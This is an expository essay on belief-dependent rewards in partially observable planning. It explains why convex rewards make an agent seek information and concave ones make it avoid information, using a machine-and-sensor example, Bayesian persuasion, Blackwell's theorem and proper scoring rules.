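# Convex and Concave Belief-Dependent Rewards: When an Agent Seeks Information and When It Avoids It

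## Beliefs, observations and rewards: the background

A belief-dependent reward depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world. The agent may also receive ordinary rewards, which depend on the actual state. Roboticists use belief-dependent rewards in machines built to gather information, and economists use them to describe people who dread bad news or look forward to good news long before anything happens to them. The agent's behavior depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward is a convex function of the probabilities (it curves upward), the agent wants to observe the world even when the information has no practical use. If the reward is concave (it curves downward), the agent has a reason not to observe, and if it is linear, observing has no value in itself.

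Making this precise takes some probability theory and a standard model of planning under uncertainty. One small example is enough for most of it.

### A machine and a sensor

A machine is either sound or faulty, with probability 0.5 each, and the agent looking after it cannot see which. The agent has a sensor that reads either "sound" or "faulty", and the reading is correct with probability 0.9 whichever state the machine is in.

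The *state* is the machine's actual condition. The agent's *belief* b is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states. With only two states, one number is enough, so let b be the probability that the machine is sound. At the start, b is 0.5.

When the sensor gives a reading, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of that reading in that state, then divides by the overall probability of the reading.

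After "sound": b = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

After "faulty": b = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

The agent can do both calculations before the sensor gives a reading. It knows that its belief will become either 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability 0.5. Its expected belief after the reading is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as its current belief.

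The average belief after a reading equals the starting belief, whatever that starting belief is. Suppose the agent had started at 0.8. The sensor would then read "sound" with probability 0.74 and raise the belief to about 0.97, or read "faulty" with probability 0.26 and lower it to about 0.31. The weighted average is again 0.8. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the reading, and taking the average multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. This leaves 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, which equals 0.8 because the probabilities of the two readings in the sound state, 0.9 and 0.1, sum to 1.

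This is the *average-belief rule*: before an observation, the expected value of a Bayesian agent's later belief equals its present belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a spread of later beliefs "Bayes plausible" when its average equals the present belief. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names the rule in its title and illustrates it with witch trials in which the court took running as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and staying as a sign that the devil had detained her. Such a court raises its belief in guilt whatever it sees, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. The rule does allow the possible changes in belief to be unequal in size. A reference entry also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the pattern in the 0.8 example, where a small chance of strong evidence one way balances a large chance of weak evidence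 the other way.

An agent's later beliefs must average to its current belief, but they are otherwise unrestricted. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that for any spread of later beliefs with the right average, there is an observation that produces it. In their example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation but must report its results honestly. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge's belief then moves to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to zero with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent.

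The rule applies only to the agent's own forecast. A bystander who knows that the machine is sound expects the agent's belief to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a bystander who knows that it is faulty expects a fall to 0.18. The blog post *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* works through the same pattern for two rival statistical models, with 0.60 in place of 0.82. On average, a model's probability rises when it is true by as much as it falls when its rival is true. Evidence moves a Bayesian agent toward the truth on average, but the agent can't tell beforehand which direction that is.

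### From one reading to a planning problem

Most agents get more than one reading and have to act between readings, and the machine may break down in the meantime. The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* used machine maintenance as an early illustration. The survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists later uses, including robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems, medical treatment planning and invasive species management.

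Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by the following parts, given here with the machine as the example:

- a set of states s (sound, faulty), a set of actions a (run the machine, read the sensor, overhaul the machine) and a set of observations o (the readings);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
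- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′;
- a *state reward* r(s, a), which depends on the true state and the action.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The last part of the model is a starting belief. In *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Krishnamurthy (2015) sets out the order of events in each round. The agent picks an action based on what it knows and receives a reward or cost. The state then changes at random, and the agent gets a noisy observation of the new state, which it adds to what it knows. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

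"What it knows" is the awkward part, because the list of past actions and observations grows without end. The belief solves this. If the machine doesn't change between readings, an agent that has seen "sound", "faulty", "sound" is at 0.9, exactly where a single "sound" would have put it, and it has no use for remembering which of the two histories it had. In the language of statistics the belief is a *sufficient statistic* for the history: once the agent has it, nothing else about the past helps to predict the state. The full update has to allow for changes in the world as well as for the reading:

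b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in, and the denominator is the overall chance of the observation.

Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example. A robot stands in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and the robot initially gives each of them a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten (otherwise it goes west, and at a wall it stays put). It doesn't see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. It tries east once more, again doesn't see the goal, and the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The robot has learned a good deal from two moves without seeing the goal. It also needs the whole belief, because an agent that kept only the most probable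 state couldn't tell that it was lost and ought to consult a map.

Once the belief stands in for the history, the problem turns into one where beliefs play the part that states used to play. The reward then has to be a function of the belief too, and the natural candidate is the expected state reward:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

Suppose that running the machine earns 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is faulty. Then ρ = 10b − 20(1 − b) = 30b − 20, which is −5 at b = 0.5 and 7 at b = 0.9. The agent's actual reward still depends on the state of the machine, and ρ is only the expected reward under the belief b.

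Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, took one further step, which was to keep everything else in the model and let ρ(b, a) be a function of the belief that need not come from any r(s, a). This is a *belief reward* proper, and they named the resulting model the ρPOMDP. Nothing gets lost in the change. As *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) points out, the ordinary POMDP is simply the case where ρ happens to be the sum above. A designer can also mix the two, say by adding a measure of uncertainty to the running costs. (Araya-López and colleagues mostly considered convex ρ, because then the best total reward an agent can expect is also convex in its belief, which is a great help in computing plans.)

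### Straight, convex and concave

With two states, the belief reward for a given action is a curve over the probability, from 0 to 1, that the machine is sound. The agent is certain that the machine is faulty at 0, certain that it is sound at 1, and most uncertain at 0.5.

Pick any two points on the curve and join them with a straight line. If the curve always runs along that line, the reward is *linear*. If it always runs on or below the line, the reward is *convex*, and if it always runs on or above, *concave*. In symbols, ρ is convex when

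ρ(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≤ λρ(b₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(b₂)

for any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1. Turn the inequality round for concave, and replace it with an equals sign for linear. (Strictly speaking, a straight line passes both tests.)

The reward for running the machine, 30b − 20, is a straight line that rises from −20 to 10. Whether a reward is convex or concave depends on how its curve bends, not on where it is highest, so a convex reward need not be shaped like a bowl, nor a concave one like a dome. For example, b² and the square root of b both rise steadily from 0 to 1, and the straight line between their ends is at 0.5 at the midpoint. The curve b² is convex and lies below that line, at 0.25, while the square root of b is concave and lies above it, at about 0.71. An agent with either reward would like the machine to be sound, but the two agents value doubt differently.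 Many curves are neither convex nor concave, such as an S-shape, which is convex over one stretch and concave over the other.

The standard bowl and dome both come from *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For two states it is

H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

and its unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at b = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9, about 0.08 bits at 0.99 and zero at certainty. With more states, the formula adds up −b(s) log₂ b(s) over all of them, so that an agent looking for something in one of eight equally likely rooms faces 3 bits. Entropy is a dome, hence concave. *Negative entropy*, the same number with the sign reversed, is a bowl, hence convex. Both are symmetric: a belief of 0.1 scores the same as a belief of 0.9, so an agent with either reward has a stake in how sure it is and none in whether the machine works.

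Conventions differ between papers. Araya-López and colleagues add a constant to negative entropy so that complete ignorance scores 0 instead of −1, which moves the curve up without changing its shape. They also offer a simpler convex reward, the distance between the belief and the point of complete ignorance, which is V-shaped when there are two states. Other papers measure entropy in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. A more important difference is that some rewards are based on the level of certainty an agent has reached, and others on *information gain*, the fall in uncertainty that an observation brings.

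### Why anyone would reward a belief

The *intrinsic value of information* is the change in expected belief reward from an observation the agent cannot act on. The *instrumental value of information* is what the agent gains by choosing better actions after the observation.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026) note in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* that an ordinary POMDP accounts only for the instrumental value of information. Its agent reads the sensor only if the reading might change what it does with the machine. This is enough for many purposes. Statisticians were the first to find it too narrow. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed judging experiments by the information they yield when the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

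Araya-López and colleagues had such tasks in mind. They accept that medical diagnosis fits the ordinary model well enough, since the agent can finish with a best guess and be rewarded if it is right. Surveillance fits badly because it never ends. Their other example is the search for a hidden object. An agent can learn where the object is without seeing it, by visiting every place but one. The object hasn't moved, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect what the agent has learned. The designer could include the agent's whole history in the state, but the number of states would then grow enormously. Active localization, which Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) cite in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, is a similar case. A robot has to work out where it is, and no particular destination counts as success.

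Araya-López and colleagues report an obvious objection to belief rewards: information is always a means and never an end, so if a problem seems to need a belief reward, someone has failed to specify it properly. They answer that designers often separate the task of gathering information from the task of using it. Someone who sends a robot to explore an area may not know what it will find, let alone what to do about it. This is an argument from convenience and mostly leaves the principle behind the objection unanswered, but it is still a good argument, because a designer who can't list the later decisions can't write down the rewards that would make information valuable. Bernardo had made much the same point about scientists, who seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. Bernardo also showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility,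 given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable restriction on the utility function, which suggests that the two positions are fairly close. One drawback of belief rewards, Cooper and Velasquez complain, is that in practice people choose ρ, and its weight relative to ordinary reward, by hand for every new task.

Economists came to belief-dependent rewards by trying to describe people, who have feelings about their own uncertainty without a designer putting them there. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice to agents who feel anticipation before the uncertainty resolves, and showed that such feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. *Anticipatory Utility*, a retrospective on this work, reports that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model something like fear,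 whose effect on choice is indirect. It replies that the same argument would rule out modelling utility and beliefs. It also describes a model of AIDS testing in which people are afraid of the test. Araya-López and colleagues call convexity a natural property for a measure of information, and it surely is for a robot on patrol, but a person who avoids a free test out of fear is much easier to describe with a concave reward than a convex one.

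## What one free observation is worth: the proof for linear, convex and concave rewards

Suppose the agent can take one free reading from the sensor but can't run or overhaul the machine. It receives a reward that depends on its belief after the reading or, if it declines the reading, on its current belief. The reading can't inform any action, so any value it has must come from the shape of the reward.

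With no action to choose, ρ depends on the belief alone. The intrinsic value of the observation is

Σ Pr(o) ρ(bₒ) − ρ(b)

where bₒ is the belief after reading o and the sum runs over the possible readings. The agent should look if this number is positive and decline if it is negative. The only other ingredient is the average-belief rule, which in this notation is Σ Pr(o) bₒ(s) = b(s) for every state s.

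### Linear rewards

Let the belief reward be the expected state reward, ρ(b) = Σ b(s) r(s). The expected reward after the observation is then

Σₒ Pr(o) Σₛ bₒ(s) r(s) = Σₛ r(s) Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ(s) = Σₛ r(s) b(s) = ρ(b)

The first step swaps the order of the two sums, and the second applies the average-belief rule. The value of the observation is exactly zero for any observation and any starting belief. If the agent earns 1 when the machine is sound and nothing when it is faulty, then ρ(b) = b, and its expected reward stays at 0.5, like its expected belief. The reward for running the machine, 30b − 20, starts at −5 and moves to 7 or −17, which average to −5.

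Conversely, a designer who writes down a linear belief reward has written down an ordinary state reward, perhaps without noticing. Any belief is a weighted average of certainties, so a linear ρ must equal the same weighted average of the rewards at those certainties. If r(s) is the reward for being certain of s, then ρ(b) = Σ b(s) r(s). The constant −20 also fits this form, because probabilities sum to 1 and a constant is therefore a reward the agent gets in every state.

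A reward that depends on the true state is linear in the agent's belief only if the payment in each state does not depend on that belief. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, allow an agent's satisfaction to depend on its action, the true state and its belief. They then average over the states, using the agent's own belief, to get a function of action and belief alone. Suppose the agent earns b, the probability it assigns to the machine being sound, but only if the machine is sound. It expects to earn b with probability b, so ρ(b) = b², which is convex.

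### Convex and concave rewards

Now let ρ be convex. At the current belief b, draw a straight line ℓ that touches the curve there and lies on or below it everywhere else. A convex curve has such a line at every belief short of certainty (with more than two states it is a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions). The curve is never below the line, and averaging over readings leaves a linear function where it was, so

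Σ Pr(o) ρ(bₒ) ≥ Σ Pr(o) ℓ(bₒ) = ℓ(b) = ρ(b)

This is Jensen's inequality. For a convex ρ, the agent never loses on average by looking, and it strictly gains if the observation can move it to a belief where the curve lies above the line. For a concave ρ, the touching line lies on or above the curve, so both inequalities reverse and the agent never gains on average by looking.

In the sensor example, negative entropy is −1 at b = 0.5. Either reading leaves the agent with 0.469 bits of entropy, so the expected reward rises to −0.469, a gain of 0.531. An agent rewarded for entropy loses the same amount, going from 1 to 0.469. Lipnowski and Mathevet use a different convex reward, −b(1 − b), for an agent that cares only about how certain it is. The reading raises this reward from −0.25 to −0.09, a gain of 0.16. The two gains are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared, but both must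 be positive because both rewards are strictly convex.

A single reading can leave a convex agent worse off, which the symmetric 0.5 case doesn't show. At a starting belief of 0.8, the entropy is 0.72 bits. A reading of "sound" moves the belief to 0.97 and cuts the entropy to 0.18 bits, but "faulty" moves it to 0.31 and raises the entropy to 0.89 bits. An agent whose reward is negative entropy therefore has a 26% chance of ending up with a lower reward if it looks. It looks anyway, because the expected gain is about 0.36 bits. An agent whose reward is entropy declines, even though looking has a 26% chance of raising its reward.

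The proof concerns the agent's incentives before the reading arrives. It shows whether the agent expects the reading to raise, lower or not change its reward. An agent that is wrong about how its sensor works would still act on that expectation.

### Better observations spread the beliefs further

Agents often have to choose between a more accurate observation and a less accurate one, rather than between looking and not looking. Suppose the sensor sends its reading to a display with a loose wire, and the display shows the opposite reading one time in four. The display is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. An agent that sees only the display ends up with a belief of 0.7 or 0.3, while an agent that reads the sensor directly ends up with a belief of 0.9 or 0.1. Both pairs average to 0.5, but the more accurate observation produces beliefs that are further apart.

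An agent that sees "sound" on the display has a belief of 0.7. If it then walks over to the sensor, it will find "sound" there with probability 0.75 and move to 0.9, or "faulty" with probability 0.25 and move to 0.1. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The direct reading splits each belief the display could have produced into two beliefs with the same average, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread.

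This holds in general. Here, one observation is more informative than another if adding noise to it produces the other. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that this is the case exactly when the beliefs from the more informative observation are a mean-preserving spread of the beliefs from the other. Lipnowski and Mathevet acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, because an agent that will know more about the world afterwards faces more risk about its own beliefs beforehand. They suggest treating attitudes to information as attitudes to that risk, which explains why the curvature of the reward determines whether the agent seeks or avoids information, just as the curvature of utility determines whether it seeks or avoids gambles over money.

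A convex reward makes every such split welcome, since Jensen's inequality applies at each belief that gets split. The converse needs Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that some observation produces any spread of beliefs with the right average. Take any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ and any weight λ, and start the agent at the point between them, λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂. There is an observation that moves it to b₁ with probability λ and to b₂ otherwise. If the agent doesn't object to this observation, then

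λρ(b₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(b₂) ≥ ρ(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂)

which is the definition of convexity. An agent that never objects to any observation, from any starting belief, must therefore have a convex reward. Swap the signs and an agent that never welcomes one must have a concave reward. An agent that is always indifferent has a linear one. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove all three equivalences for an agent with a fixed starting belief, but they have to compare observations with each other as well as with not looking at all.

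Blackwell's paper also ranks observations by their usefulness in decisions. By a theorem that Blackwell credits to earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, one observation is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when it gives at least as high an average for every continuous convex function of the belief. In 1951 Blackwell could prove only for two states that this ranking agrees with the noise ranking. Sherman and Stein proved it for more states when observations have finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) relies on the usefulness ranking under the name "convex order".

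According to Lipnowski and Mathevet, almost all pairs of observations are unranked, meaning that neither is a noisy version of the other. For example, an alarm might never go off on a working machine and go off on one faulty machine in three. If the agent's belief starts at 0.5, the alarm moves it to 0, a certain fault, with probability 1/6, and to 0.6 otherwise. The alarm and the sensor are unranked because only the alarm can prove a fault and only the sensor can move the belief to 0.9. With negative entropy as the reward, the agent gains more from the sensor, 0.53 bits against 0.19. But with a convex reward that is zero above b = 0.1 and rises in a straight line to 0.1 at b = 0, it gains more from the alarm, since the sensor earns nothing. Convexity guarantees that an agent prefers more information to less, but it doesn't determine which of two unranked observations the agent will choose.

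### Adding a linear term changes nothing

Suppose we add a linear function of the belief to the agent's reward ρ(b). The value of an observation is then the sum of its value under ρ and its value under the linear function. Every observation has zero value under a linear function, so the addition doesn't change the intrinsic value of information.

An agent with the reward 5b − H(b) likes certainty and also strongly wants the machine to be sound. Starting from b = 0.5, the reading raises its expected reward from 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 to 2.5 − 0.469 = 2.031. The gain is 0.531, the same as without the 5b term. If the coefficient were 5,000 instead of 5, a "faulty" reading would sharply lower the agent's reward, but the agent would still value taking the reading at 0.531.

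If an agent's reward is linear in its belief, the possible good news exactly offsets the possible bad news on average, however much the agent minds a faulty machine. Strongly disliking bad news is therefore not enough to explain why an agent avoids it. A belief reward can explain avoidance only if it is concave, so that a fall in the belief lowers the reward more than an equal rise increases it.

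The same subtraction lets us compare two agents. If the first agent's reward minus the second's is convex, the first agent values every observation at least as much as the second does. The two agents value every observation equally only if the difference is linear. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) gives the corresponding result for agents that act on what they learn.

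Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, put the cancellation to use in explaining why two common measures of information agree. One is the fall in entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new belief p has moved from the old belief b:

D(p, b) = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s) / b(s))

The fall in entropy and the divergence can differ widely for a single reading. Starting from a belief of 0.8, a reading of "faulty" raises entropy by 0.17 bits, while the divergence is 0.82 bits. Their expected values are both about 0.36 bits, because the divergence equals the fall in entropy plus a term proportional to the change in the belief, and the expected change in the belief is zero. Geometrically, the divergence is the vertical gap, at the new belief, between the curve of negative entropy and its tangent at the old belief, which is the line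 ℓ from the proof of Jensen's inequality. The value of an observation is the average size of that gap.

Linear terms also give a quick test of whether one observation is a spread of another. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that, in the two-state case, every convex curve is a linear function plus a mixture of "hockey sticks", curves that are flat up to some belief t and rise in a straight line after it. The linear part cancels, so only the hockey sticks need checking. For the machine, the hockey stick that starts at 0.8 averages 0.05 with the sensor and 0 with the faulty display. The one that starts at 0.5 averages 0.2 with the sensor and 0.1 with the display. The display's average is not higher than the sensor's for any t.

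The invariance holds only for free observations. A linear term is a state reward, and once the agent can act, a state reward may well change what it does. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* adds linear terms to a belief reward without changing the best plan, but the terms must have a special form that cancels from one step to the next.

### How strong the incentive is

Jensen's inequality allows equality, so an informative reading can leave the expected value of a convex reward unchanged. Araya-López and colleagues' V-shaped reward, which is proportional to |b − 0.5|, gives an example. Suppose the agent's belief starts at 0.8 and its sensor is poorer, right only 70% of the time. A reading of "sound" moves the belief to 0.90, and "faulty" moves it to 0.63. Both beliefs are on the right arm of the V, which is straight, so the expected reward stays at 0.3. The reading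 lowers expected entropy by about 0.08 bits, but an agent given this reward to make it gather information would not give up any reward to get the reading.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, work out how the value of an observation depends on the curve near the starting belief. Their curves are the value functions of agents that act on what they learn, but the geometry is the same for any convex reward of the same shape. They find three cases:

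- If every belief the observation can produce lies on the same straight piece as the starting belief, the value is zero.
- If the curve bends smoothly around the starting belief, the value is roughly proportional to the average squared change in belief.
- If the curve has a kink at the starting belief and the observation moves the belief across it, the value is roughly proportional to the average change itself.

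For weak observations, the difference between a smooth reward and a kinked one is large. If an agent's belief is 0.5 and its sensor is right 51% of the time, an observation moves the belief by 0.01 either way. Negative entropy, which is smooth at 0.5, rises by about 0.0003 bits, while the V-shaped reward, which has its kink there, rises by 0.01. De Lara and Gossner also consider an agent that watches a noisy signal continuously. At first, the typical change in belief grows with the square root of the time spent watching. The initial value of watching per unit of time is therefore zero on a straight piece, positive and finite on a smooth curve, and infinite at a kink.

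Concave rewards have the same three cases with the sign reversed. Lipnowski and Mathevet model cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having to change one's mind, as a penalty equal to the distance between the new belief and the old one. The graph of this reward against the new belief is an upside-down V with its point at the starting belief, wherever that is, so even slight evidence lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how far it moves the belief.

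A reward's convexity is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave. If each observation carries a small penalty, an agent on a nearly straight stretch of a convex curve will observe no more often than an agent with a linear reward.

### A reward that bends both ways

Many natural rewards are neither convex nor concave. A designer who wants the agent to be "at least 90% sure that the machine is sound" might give it a reward of 1 when b is at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The reward curve is flat on both sides of a jump at 0.9.

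An agent at 0.5 earns 0 without a reading. With probability 0.5 the sensor reads "sound" and raises its belief to 0.9, just enough to earn 1, so a reading raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.5. An agent at 0.95 already earns 1. A "sound" reading would move it to 0.994, where it still earns 1, but a "faulty" reading would move it to 0.68, where it earns 0. The probability of "sound" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so a reading lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.86. The first agent therefore wants the reading and the second would give up some reward to avoid it, even though they have the same reward function and the same sensor.

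The full pattern, for a single reading from this sensor, is as follows.

| Starting belief in "sound" | What one reading does to the expected reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | nothing: even "sound" leaves the agent short of 0.9 |
| from 0.5 up to 0.9 | raises it from 0 to 0.1 + 0.8b |
| from 0.9 up to about 0.988 | lowers it from 1 to 0.1 + 0.8b |
| above about 0.988 | nothing: even "faulty" leaves the agent above 0.9 |

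A small drop in the sensor's accuracy would also remove the incentive to look. If the sensor were right 89% of the time instead of 90%, a reading of "sound" would raise the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.89, and the value of looking would fall from 0.5 to zero.

The agent at 0.95 would no doubt like to hear only good news. It can't arrange this because, as Lipnowski and Mathevet point out, a messenger who reports only good news reveals bad news by staying silent.

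### The best observation for any reward

If the agent could choose any observation at all, which would it pick? Kamenica and Gentzkow answered this question for a persuader who controls what someone else observes. Their solution is easiest to see as a drawing. Plot the reward against the belief, and join every pair of points on the curve with a straight line. Above each starting belief, mark the highest point that the curve or any of these lines reaches. The marks form the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the original. (Kamenica and Gentzkow's own term is "concave closure".)

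The height of the envelope at the starting belief is the highest expected reward that any observation can bring. A line between two points on the curve represents an observation that leads to one of those two beliefs, and the line's height at the starting belief is the expected reward from that observation. Observations can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, and no others, so the expected reward can reach the envelope but not exceed it. With more than two states, the construction may have to join more than two points. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that the method also works for an agent with feelings about its own beliefs.

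For a concave reward, the envelope is the reward curve itself, and the agent does best with no information. For a convex reward, the envelope is the straight line joining the rewards at certainty, and full information is best. When the reward is neither concave nor convex, partial information can be better than either.

The threshold reward is a case of this. Its envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at b = 0 to 1 at b = 0.9, and stays at 1 from there on. At 0.5 its height is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.556. Looking at nothing earns the agent 0. A perfect test would earn it 0.5, because the machine is sound half the time. The best observation moves the belief to exactly 0.9 with probability 5/9 and to exactly 0 with probability 4/9. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a formula for building the observation from the beliefs it should produce:

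Pr(reading | state) = (belief in the state after the reading) × Pr(reading) / (starting belief in the state)

A favorable reading is a "pass". A sound machine passes with probability 0.9 × (5/9) / 0.5 = 1, and a faulty one with probability 0.1 × (5/9) / 0.5 = 1/9. The ideal test for this agent therefore passes every sound machine and one in nine faulty ones. Certainty that the machine is sound earns the agent no more than a belief of 0.9, and the agent can reach 0.9 more often than it can reach certainty. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example uses the same strategy. A perfect investigation would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty, whereas the prosecutor's imperfect one convicts 60%.

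The agent at 0.5 welcomes any observation over none, since its reward can't fall below zero, but it prefers the leaky test to a perfect one. So liking information at a single starting belief doesn't prove that a reward is convex. Once the agent reaches 0.9, it will want to stop, because one reading from the sensor would lower its expected reward from 1 to 0.82.

These results don't depend on the jump. The smooth S-shaped reward 3b² − 2b³ is convex up to 0.5 and concave beyond it. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the agent expects to earn 0.5 with no information, with full information, or with the sensor, whose possible gain and loss cancel. But the line from the origin that is tangent to the upper part of the curve touches it at b = 0.75, and a test that moves the belief to 0.75 with probability 2/3 and to 0 otherwise earns 0.5625 on average. Someone who offered this agent only a perfect test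 would find it indifferent and might conclude that its reward was linear.

In practice the envelope is only an upper bound, because an agent with one sensor is limited to the observations that sensor can produce, and these may not include anything close to the ideal test.

### The dependence on Bayes' rule

Every result above relies on the average-belief rule, which holds only for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and correctly forecasts its own updating. If the agent at 0.5 fully believes "sound" readings and ignores "faulty" ones, it ends up at 0.9 or 0.5, and its average belief rises to 0.7. The linear reward ρ(b) = b then gives it an extra 0.2 on average for looking. Subtler departures from Bayes' rule can matter too. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows for broad classes of updating rules that an agent must be Bayesian if it always prefers more information and can always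 benefit from strictly more information in some decision. So even an agent with an ordinary state reward can have a reason to turn down information if it doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

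## Convex rewards as a guess to be scored, concave rewards as an opponent's move

The proof for convex rewards used a straight line that touches the reward curve at the current belief and never rises above it. Now draw such a line at every belief. None of them rises above the curve, and at every belief at least one of them reaches it, so the curve is the highest of its touching lines. Each line is linear in the belief, so it is the expected value of some state reward. Give each line a label g, and let r(s, g) be its height at the belief that is certain of state s. Then

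ρ(b) = max over g of Σ b(s) r(s, g)

This is the expected reward of an agent that forms a belief, picks a g, and receives an ordinary reward that depends on g and the true state. We can think of g as a guess about the state and r(s, g) as its score. The V-shaped reward from earlier is the simplest case. If the agent guesses "sound" or "faulty" and earns 1 when it is right, its expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, which equals |b − 0.5| + 0.5.

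Conversely, taking the highest of any set of lines at each belief gives a convex function. This is because the agent has to use a single line at an average of two beliefs, but can use a different line at each of the two.

g does not have to be a guess. De Lara and Gossner give an example with three useful actions, which pay 3, 2 and 0 in one state and 0, 2 and 2.5 in the other. If p is the probability of the second state, the agent's best expected payoff is the highest of 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p, and the safe action is best for p between 1/3 and 4/5. They prove that information has positive value exactly when it can make a previously optimal action suboptimal. If p starts at 0.5, a sensor that is right 60% of the time moves it to 0.4 or 0.6, where the safe action is still best, so the reading is worth nothing. A sensor that is right 90% of the time moves p to 0.1 or 0.9, where the agent expects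 2.7 or 2.25, so the reading is worth 0.475. If the model leaves out the actions and keeps only the curve of best expected payoff against p, the same 0.475 becomes an intrinsic value of information.

### Scores that make honesty the best report

To get a smooth curve, let the agent's guess be a probability g that the machine is sound. The *logarithmic score* pays log₂ g if the machine is sound and log₂(1 − g) if it is faulty. The agent expects

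b log₂ g + (1 − b) log₂(1 − g)

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives b/g = (1 − b)/(1 − g), so the best report is g = b. The expected score is then negative entropy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the usual training loss for language models is this score with its sign reversed.

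The *squared-error score* pays −(1 − g)² if the machine is sound and −g² if it is faulty. Its expected value is

−b(1 − g)² − (1 − b)g² = −b(1 − b) − (g − b)²

Again the best report is g = b, which leaves −b(1 − b), the convex reward that Lipnowski and Mathevet used. An agent whose belief is 0.9 faces these expected scores:

| Report | Logarithmic score (bits) | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|
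| 0.8 | −0.522 | −0.100 |
| 0.9 | −0.469 | −0.090 |
| 0.99 | −0.677 | −0.098 |
| 1 | minus infinity | −0.100 |

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The 0–1 score for guessing "sound" or "faulty" is proper but not strictly so, since beliefs of 0.6 and 0.95 lead to the same guess. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper, such as one equal to the probability the agent reported for the true state. At a belief of 0.9, the agent expects 0.82 from an honest report and 0.9 from reporting 1, so it exaggerates.

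Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a rigorous version of a result they credit to McCarthy and Savage. Apart from some technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when the expected score of an honest report is a convex function G of the belief and each report's score is a line touching G at that report. For two states this gives a recipe:

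score if sound = G(g) + (1 − g)G′(g)

score if faulty = G(g) − gG′(g)

where G′ is the slope. These are the heights of the touching line at its two ends. Take the convex reward b². The recipe pays 2g − g² if the machine is sound and −g² if it is faulty. The agent expects 2bg − g², which is highest at g = b, where it equals b².

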